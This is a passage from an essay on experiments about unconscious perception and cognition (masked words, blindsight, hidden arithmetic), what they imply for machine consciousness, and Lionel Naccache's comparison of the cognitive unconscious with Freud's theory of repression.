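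The second is combining mental operations in a new way. Merikle, Joordens and Stolz asked people to name the colour of a string, red or green, after showing them the word RED or GREEN. People are normally faster when word and colour match. The experimenters made them conflict on 75% of trials, so GREEN usually meant that red was coming. People who could see the word learned to use this and became faster on the conflicting trials. When a mask hid the word, they were still faster on matching pairs.

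The third is starting an intentional action. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point accurately to objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. They do this only when asked to guess, and never reach for such an object spontaneously. This limit is partly a result of the method, because researchers decide whether a person is conscious of something largely by whether the person reports it, and a report is itself an intentional action. If a patient did begin to reach for these objects unprompted, many researchers would conclude that the patient could see them.

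The amygdala results are hard to reconcile with the first limit, Dehaene and Naccache's claim that no active representation of a hidden stimulus lasts beyond a few hundred milliseconds without conscious amplification. In 2005 Naccache's own team recorded an effect at 870 milliseconds. A slow chain of processing stages could produce a late response without any one stage storing the word for that long. But if the women's attention sustained the signal, as the team suggested, amplification can prolong an unconscious representation without making it conscious, and the limit is less strict than the 2001 paper implies.

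### Hidden instructions

Lau and Passingham's *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex* (2007) tested whether a hidden cue can influence which task people prepare to do, an operation that plausibly needs consciousness. At the start of each trial, a square or a diamond told participants whether to judge the sound or the meaning of the next word. A smaller square or diamond appeared just before, and the visible shape masked it. When the hidden shape indicated the other task, people responded more slowly and made more mistakes. In the scanner, activity fell in the areas needed for the correct task and rose in those needed for the wrong one, as if participants had partly prepared for it. Part of the prefrontal cortex was also involved.

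Glimpses of the hidden shape do not explain the interference well, because it appeared when people could not tell the shapes apart and was weaker when they could. But the less visible shape came 83 milliseconds before the cue and the more visible one only 16, so the less visible one had longer to take effect. The sample was also small. Leonard and Chiu, in *What You Set Is Not What You See*, note that Lau and Passingham scanned 12 people and discarded two who had done better in the condition meant to be harder to see, which lowers the group's visibility score. They add that the prefrontal activity may reflect a conflict between the two shapes, and that participants were paying attention to exactly this kind of shape at exactly that moment.

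Dehaene accepts that such results may qualify the second limit, but points out that participants had done hundreds of trials with visible cues before the hidden ones began to have an effect. By then, the link between a diamond and a task was routine. The experiment is therefore evidence against the older idea that only conscious information drives prefrontal control, but it does not show anyone devising a new strategy from a hidden cue, as Merikle's participants did from a visible one.

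### Hidden arithmetic

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) posed a more serious challenge in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*. Solving 9 − 3 − 4 means subtracting 3, keeping the 6 in mind and then subtracting 4, so doing it unconsciously would break both of the first two limits. To hide a sum for long enough, they used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees the sum while the other sees bright patterns that change ten times a second. The patterns can keep the sum out of awareness for seconds. After 1.7 or 2 seconds, a visible number appeared and participants read it aloud. They were faster when the number was the answer to the hidden subtraction.

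Three-number additions had no such effect, although people find them easier. Sklar and colleagues suggested that the answers had come too soon and faded, but shortening the display did not produce an effect either. They did find one with two-number additions after changing the task. When people judged whether a visible sum such as 9 + 6 = 15 was correct, they made errors on 3.2% of trials after a hidden sum with the same answer and 4.4% after one with a different answer. This effect could come from remembering that 8 + 7 is 15, which involves no intermediate step, so the case for multi-step calculation depends on the subtraction results.

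In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data. Some target numbers are quicker to say than others, and once Moors and Hesselmann allowed for this, the evidence for a subtraction effect became weak. When they analysed subtraction and addition together, the best-fitting model included no effect of the hidden sums. They also found no sign of quantity priming, in which participants who had unconsciously arrived at 2 would say "3" faster than "7".

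Attempts to repeat the experiment have not firmly supported its result. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reported the retraction of one replication because its own results could not be reproduced. According to FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in a database of replications, Karpinski and colleagues did find an effect for subtraction in 2018, but described it as weak. Other claims of complex unconscious processing have also proved hard to replicate. Tal and Mudrik (2024) cite Mudrik's own earlier finding that people unconsciously register whether an object fits its surroundings, which larger studies, one of them hers, failed to reproduce. The evidence for unconscious arithmetic is still too uncertain to overturn the limits that Dehaene and Naccache proposed.

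### What follows for machines

In their 2001 paper, Dehaene and Naccache also concluded that the complexity of a computation does not determine whether it can run unconsciously. Recognising a face, reading a word and keeping one's balance require complex computation, yet the brain can do them without attention because it has specialised circuits for them. Subtracting 8 from 21 is far simpler, but it takes conscious effort.

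The same reasoning applies to machines. Sorting words by meaning does not show that a program is conscious, because human brains can do some of this with words that people have not consciously seen. But the human evidence supports this argument only for modest abilities, such as detecting the threat in a single word or the size of a single number, and the effects are usually faint and brief. No experiment described here shows a person unconsciously holding a conversation or planning a journey, so none shows that these things can be done without consciousness. Anyone who treats such abilities as signs of consciousness in a machine still has to explain why the machine would need consciousness for them. The three operations are a hypothesis about how human brains are organised, and a machine might achieve the same results in another way.

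The masking experiments indicate that some processing of meaning can take place without consciousness, but they do not establish the much stronger claim that machines are unconscious. Showing that a particular machine is unconscious would take a theory of what consciousness requires and evidence that the machine does not meet those requirements.

Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued along these lines in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017). They distinguished two kinds of conscious computation. One makes information globally available, as in the workspace theory. The other monitors one's own processing, for example by judging how certain one is. In their view, the machines of the time mostly carried out the kinds of computation that the human brain performs unconsciously. That judgement depended on how those machines worked, so it may not apply to later designs.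 It also depends on accepting that consciousness consists of these computations. Dehaene and Naccache had presented the link between global availability and subjective experience as a postulate. Someone who rejects it could doubt that a machine with a global workspace experiences anything, or think that a machine without one might.

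## Le Nouvel Inconscient and the comparison with Freud

In *Le Nouvel Inconscient*, eight years after the first masked-number experiment, Naccache asked whether the unconscious he had been measuring was the one Freud had described. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, many experimental psychologists reject any connection with Freud, while sympathisers of psychoanalysis see the experiments as support for his theories. Naccache disagreed with both camps. He thought Freud had been wrong about the unconscious, but he had read Freud closely for years and considered it barbaric to write about the unconscious without discussing him.

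The anthropologist Jacques Galinier (2008) describes the book's three parts in *Lionel Naccache, Le Nouvel Inconscient. Freud, Christophe Colomb des neurosciences*. The first presents the cognitive unconscious, the experimentally studied mental processing that people cannot report or use deliberately. The second covers psychoanalysis. The third compares the two theories in detail and casts Freud as the Christopher Columbus of the mind.

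### Blindsight, neglect and the visual brain

The book's evidence begins with blindsight, the ability of some people with brain damage to locate things they say they cannot see. The psychoanalyst Claude Smadja (2020), in *Inconscient psychanalytique, inconscient cognitif*, retells an experiment from the book. Researchers show points of light in the blind part of a patient's visual field, and the patient reports seeing nothing. But when they ask the patient to look towards the lights, the patient's eyes move to them very accurately. Brain imaging shows a second pathway that bypasses the damaged visual cortex. Naccache describes it as an ancient circuit below the cortex.

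Smadja associates the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson with the older view that unconscious activity belongs to the lower parts of the nervous system. Blindsight alone would fit this view, but spatial neglect fits it less well. Neglect most often follows damage to the right parietal lobe. People with it behave as if the left side of space did not exist, and may eat only the food on the right half of a plate. Their visual cortex is often intact, so an object they fail to notice can still activate it. The book's publisher, Odile Jacob, describes them as knowing what is going on in a part of space they cannot see.

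Unconscious reading of hidden words also counts against the older view, since reading requires the cortex. Naccache concluded that visual consciousness has no "anatomical sanctuary" (p. 95) and that unconscious perception occurs in all the visual regions of the brain. The 2009 recordings later supported him, although they showed that activity lasts longer and spreads further when a word is visible.

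If conscious and unconscious processing share the same brain regions, they may also affect each other. Naccache claims that conscious attitudes shape some unconscious processing. His finding that hidden numbers have an effect only when people expect a target is good evidence for this. He also claims (p. 209) that unconscious processes cannot lead a person to adopt a new strategy. This claim matters more for the argument against Freud, but the evidence for it is weaker.

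### What Freud meant by the unconscious

Freud developed his theory while treating patients. His colleague Josef Breuer had hypnotised people with hysteria, whose symptoms had no physical cause that doctors could find. Their symptoms eased when they recalled forgotten painful events. Freud gave up hypnosis and asked patients to say whatever came to mind. Smadja explains that Freud then noticed that patients resisted certain memories. He inferred that a force was keeping these memories out of consciousness, and called the process repression. The more strongly a patient resisted a memory, the deeper in the unconscious Freud placed it.

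*Neural Networks of Unconscious Processes* defines the three systems into which Freud divided the mind. The conscious system contains what a person is perceiving and thinking now. The preconscious contains what a person can bring to mind by attending to it, such as a friend's address. The unconscious, by far the largest, contains repressed wishes and impulses, and the mind's defences block direct access to them.

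Naccache finds that Freud and the experiments agree that unconscious mental life is rich and that every mental content is unconscious before it can become conscious. The brain recordings fit the second point, since hidden and visible words produce similar activity at first.

### Three conflicts

The first conflict concerns the border between the preconscious and the unconscious. Freud believed that different laws govern the two systems. In the unconscious, mental energy moves freely from one idea to another, often through puns and chance similarities of sound, while in the preconscious it is more stable. Masking experiments reveal no such border. Weakening the mask is enough to let a hidden number enter consciousness.

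The neuroscientist Eric Kandel has suggested that Freud's two systems might correspond to different memory systems, according to *Integrating neuropsychoanalytic and neuropsychiatric perspectives into psychiatric clinical neuroscience curricula*. That could give the border between Freud's systems a basis in the brain, but someone would still have to show that one of these memory systems stores forbidden wishes.

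Repression is the most serious conflict between Naccache's account and Freud's. *Le cerveau décide-t-il de mes actions ?* (2011), a review essay on the website EspacesTemps.net, describes how Naccache made the argument in a 2010 book chapter. To repress an idea, the mind has to identify it as unacceptable, reject it and keep it out. Naccache regards this as strategic control, similar to deliberate attention, and the experiments suggest that strategic control requires consciousness. In his view, Freud therefore credited the unconscious with an ability that only consciousness has. Naccache adds that unconscious representations of a stimulus fade quickly, whereas a repressed wish would have to remain active for years.

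But on page 209 Naccache denies only that unconscious processes can produce a *new* strategy. After hundreds of practice trials, shapes that people did not consciously see could partly prepare them for a task. Similarly, a child who repeatedly turned away from a frightening thought might come to do so automatically, before becoming aware of it.

The neuropsychoanalyst Mark Solms makes a related proposal in *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy*. He thinks the cognitive unconscious consists of predictions that have become automatic because they work well. Repressed predictions, in his view, became automatic too early, when the person could not solve a problem, as often happens in childhood. Solms offers this as an opinion, without experimental confirmation, but Naccache's argument does not rule out this form of repression.

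Experiments on forgetting do not settle the question. In the think/no-think task, participants see a reminder of something and try not to recall it. Hendrickx, Tousart and Drouin (2025), in *If Freud had known…*, present the results as a biological counterpart of repression, because part of the prefrontal cortex becomes active and inhibits the hippocampus, on which memory for events depends. However, participants do this because an experimenter has asked them to. *Psychodynamic Experience Enhances Recognition of Hidden Childhood Trauma* likewise objects that such experiments study conscious suppression and therefore cannot validate Freud's unconscious repression. If anything, the experiments fit Naccache's view that keeping a memory out of mind takes conscious control.

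The third conflict is that Freud linked the unconscious system exclusively to a person's earliest years. The cognitive unconscious has no such limit, since hidden numbers can influence participants according to instructions they have only just received.

Naccache concludes that the two kinds of unconscious are "largely incompatible" (p. 360). The conflicts over the preconscious and childhood show that Freud and the experimenters were describing different things, but a mind could contain both. Only the argument about repression gives a reason to doubt that Freud's unconscious exists, and that argument depends on how far control can become automatic.

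### Freud as Columbus

Naccache then asks why anyone should still be interested in psychoanalysis. He sets aside what Freud wrote about the unconscious and looks at Freud's practice of consciously interpreting mental life. He compares Freud to Columbus, who reached America and thought he had reached the Indies. In Naccache's view, Freud discovered an immense mental continent, that of conscious interpretation, and wrongly called it the unconscious (p. 379).

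Naccache calls these interpretations fictions. In *Neuropsychologie des interprétations et des croyances*, a lecture from 2009 or later, he defines a fiction as the product of interpreting something and believing the interpretation, whether or not it is correct.

His main example comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The patient looks at a cross on a screen, and the word *sortez* ("leave") appears to the left of it. Each half of the brain receives what appears on the opposite side, so only the right half receives the instruction. The patient gets up to leave. Speech depends mainly on the left half, which has no information about the word. Asked why he is leaving, the patient confidently says, and believes, that he is thirsty and is going to get a drink.

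People with intact brains make similar mistakes. Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

Naccache compares Freud to a split-brain patient. In his view, Freud could not observe the processes that produce a dream or a slip of the tongue, so he invented a story about repressed wishes to explain them. However, the split-brain experimenter knows why the patient stood up, while nobody has comparable knowledge of what caused a particular dream. The comparison shows that people can sincerely invent explanations, but showing that Freud did so would take independent evidence of what causes dreams and slips.

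Naccache's book describes a patient who, after weeks in intensive care, no longer felt the same about his children's problems and said that coming close to death had changed his view of what mattered in life. Naccache calls this a "fictional" philosophy of existence and discusses it alongside cases in which brain damage removes the normal emotional response to familiar people. Brain damage may well explain the change, but coming close to death can also alter someone's priorities, and we can't tell from the patient's account which was the cause.

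The lecture also complicates the Columbus comparison. Naccache proposes that the brain first generates an interpretation unconsciously, that the person believes it as soon as they become aware of it, and that correcting it takes conscious effort. He quotes a woman waiting for a lift who expects a neighbour to step out. When the doors open, she sees nobody at eye level. She thinks of a child, then of two much stranger explanations, before realising that a woman has crouched down to look for a key in her bag. If interpretations begin this way, Freud was partly right to look for their source in the unconscious, although a quick guess about a neighbour involves no repressed wish.

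### What remains of the treatment

Naccache does not want to abolish psychoanalytic treatment. On page 430 he describes its interpretations as fictional principles that make sense to people who share a culture, a way of life and a history. The only essential condition for success is that therapist and patient find some coherence in these interpretations. For example, an analyst's suggestion that a patient fears his father can help even if it doesn't uncover a repressed memory, provided it gives the patient a way of understanding his life that he can believe.

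This would explain how psychoanalysis could help people even if Freud's theory is false, and why its interpretations change from one period to another. It would also mean that Freud's ideas have no special role in the treatment. If coherence is what matters, an equally coherent interpretation from another school of therapy should work just as well. Testing that would require comparing treatments, not running experiments with hidden words.

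### Replies to Naccache

Galinier admires the book but thinks Naccache wrote it somewhat hastily. He complains that it leaves out the psychoanalyst André Green, who had already responded to the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, and the work of Solms, Oliver Turnbull and Oliver Sacks linking psychoanalysis to the brain. The complaint is fair, because Naccache declares the two approaches incompatible and so should have answered the people trying to combine them. He later joined their discussions, speaking at a Collège de France symposium on neuroscience and psychoanalysis in 2008 and publishing *A Few Suggestions about Suggestion, Psychoanalysis, and Neuroscience* in the journal *Neuropsychoanalysis* in 2010.

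The EspacesTemps.net essay defends repression by arguing that people do not decide to repress, and it offers as proof the hidden meanings that return in what patients say during analysis. It adds that repression works in retrospect, on an event that the person perceived at the time but did not understand. The first point mostly restates Freud's position rather than answering Naccache's question of whether such a process could work without conscious control. The returning meanings are also weak proof, because Naccache would attribute them to interpretation by the patient and the analyst.

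Smadja objects more broadly that laboratory experiments provide information about the brain's structure and functioning but never about the meaning of mental events. He quotes Green's complaint that scientists study whatever they can make objective, even when it reveals little about how a mind is organised. For Smadja, the two kinds of unconscious belong to different levels of reality, and each discipline should keep its independence, just as physicists work with four forces they have not unified.

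The amygdala recordings did show a response to meaning in one sense, since the response depended on whether a word was threatening. Smadja is concerned with more personal meaning, such as what a symptom means in one patient's life, which masking experiments do not study. But his division does not protect Freud from experimental evidence, because Freud also made claims about causes. In *L'inconscient freudien entre science et fiction*, Alfandary (2018) writes that Freud presented it as a scientific law that every mental event has a cause, and that he wanted psychoanalysis to count as a science. Evidence about what the mind can do without consciousness is therefore relevant to repression.

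Alfandary also explains that Freud treated the unconscious as a hypothesis to be proved by logic, not experiment. Consciousness has gaps, such as slips and dreams that people cannot account for, and Freud inferred unconscious mental acts to fill them. Such an inference becomes weaker when someone offers another explanation of the same gaps, as Naccache does.

In a 2016 abstract, *Why psycho-analysis is often theoretically incorrect, but still relevant for cognitive neuroscience*, Naccache again calls Freud's concept of the unconscious theoretically invalid. He repeats the comparison with Columbus and argues that the methods of Freud and many other psychoanalysts contain valuable clues to how consciousness interprets and believes.

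### Could hidden words reveal repression?

In *The Anna Karenina Theory of the Unconscious* (2011), the philosopher Ned Block proposes that conscious states are all alike, while each unconscious state is unconscious in its own way. A masked word is unconscious because an experimenter has made it hard to see, whereas a repressed memory, if Freud was right, is unconscious because the person's own mind keeps it out of awareness. Masking therefore cannot reproduce all of repression, but it might reveal one part of it if people avoided certain masked words because of what the words meant to them.

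Naccache's group found that people read masked threatening words more easily than masked neutral ones. A simple theory of defence would predict the opposite, but a word like "wound" may have nothing to do with a reader's private conflicts.

Bazan, Kushwaha and colleagues (2019), in *Phonological Ambiguity Detection Outside of Consciousness and Its Defensive Avoidance*, looked for avoidance in 31 people. They showed an unmasked word, such as "door", for one millisecond. About three-quarters of a second later, they showed two others together for one millisecond. One was the first word with its sounds reversed, such as "road", and the other was unrelated, such as "lung". Participants guessed which was more similar to the first word. Each person completed 30 of these trials and 30 control trials in which neither word matched. In a separate test, participants tried to tell words from blank cards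 and scored a d′ of 0.04, close to chance.

With the words on paper, participants chose the reversed word 22.7 times out of 30, compared with 14.8 in the control condition. With hidden words, they chose it 13.9 times, compared with 15.0, not a significant difference. Bazan and colleagues then compared each person's choices with their score on a social desirability questionnaire. High scorers deny common faults, for example by claiming never to have deliberately hurt someone's feelings, which the researchers took as a sign of defensiveness. High scorers chose the reversed word less often (r = −0.51). A brain response about a third of a second after the word pair also showed no overall difference, but it correlated with people's choices (r = 0.43) and with their questionnaire scores (r = −0.49).

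Bazan and colleagues conclude that defensive people unconsciously avoid ambiguous words. The evidence is weak. With 31 people, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about −0.19 to −0.73. The researchers also analysed other brain responses that they do not report, and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The spread of the scores raises a further doubt. If some people were drawn to the reversed word and others avoided it, their scores should vary more than they would by chance. The number of heads in thirty coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 2.7. The published figures imply about 2.2 for the trials with reversed words and 2.8 for the control trials, so participants' scores varied no more than if they had been guessing. Small opposite tendencies could still be present, but the scores show no evidence of them.

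Even a solid result would be weak evidence for repression, because "door" and "road" are not forbidden thoughts. Bazan and colleagues themselves suggest that people may avoid ambiguity because it takes mental effort, an explanation that requires no repressed wish.

They also describe an older experiment that provides better evidence of avoidance. People tried to identify which of four familiar words had appeared for one millisecond, either by looking hard or by letting a word pop into their minds. Those who preferred to look hard scored below the 25% expected by chance when they had to let a word pop up. Scoring reliably below chance requires some information about the word. Researchers outside the original laboratory replicated the experiment. But the avoidance depended on whether the instructions suited the person, which fits Freud's theory no better than it fits Naccache's claim that conscious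 attitudes shape unconscious processing.

A stronger test would compare words related to each person's own conflicts with words that are equally emotional for that person but unrelated to any conflict. If people avoided only the conflict-related words, and only when they could not see them, they would be showing something like an unconscious defence. But this would be a defence against a word that had just appeared, whereas Freud's theory concerns memories and wishes that a person keeps out of consciousness for years. Finding those would require evidence about the person's past as well as responses to hidden words.
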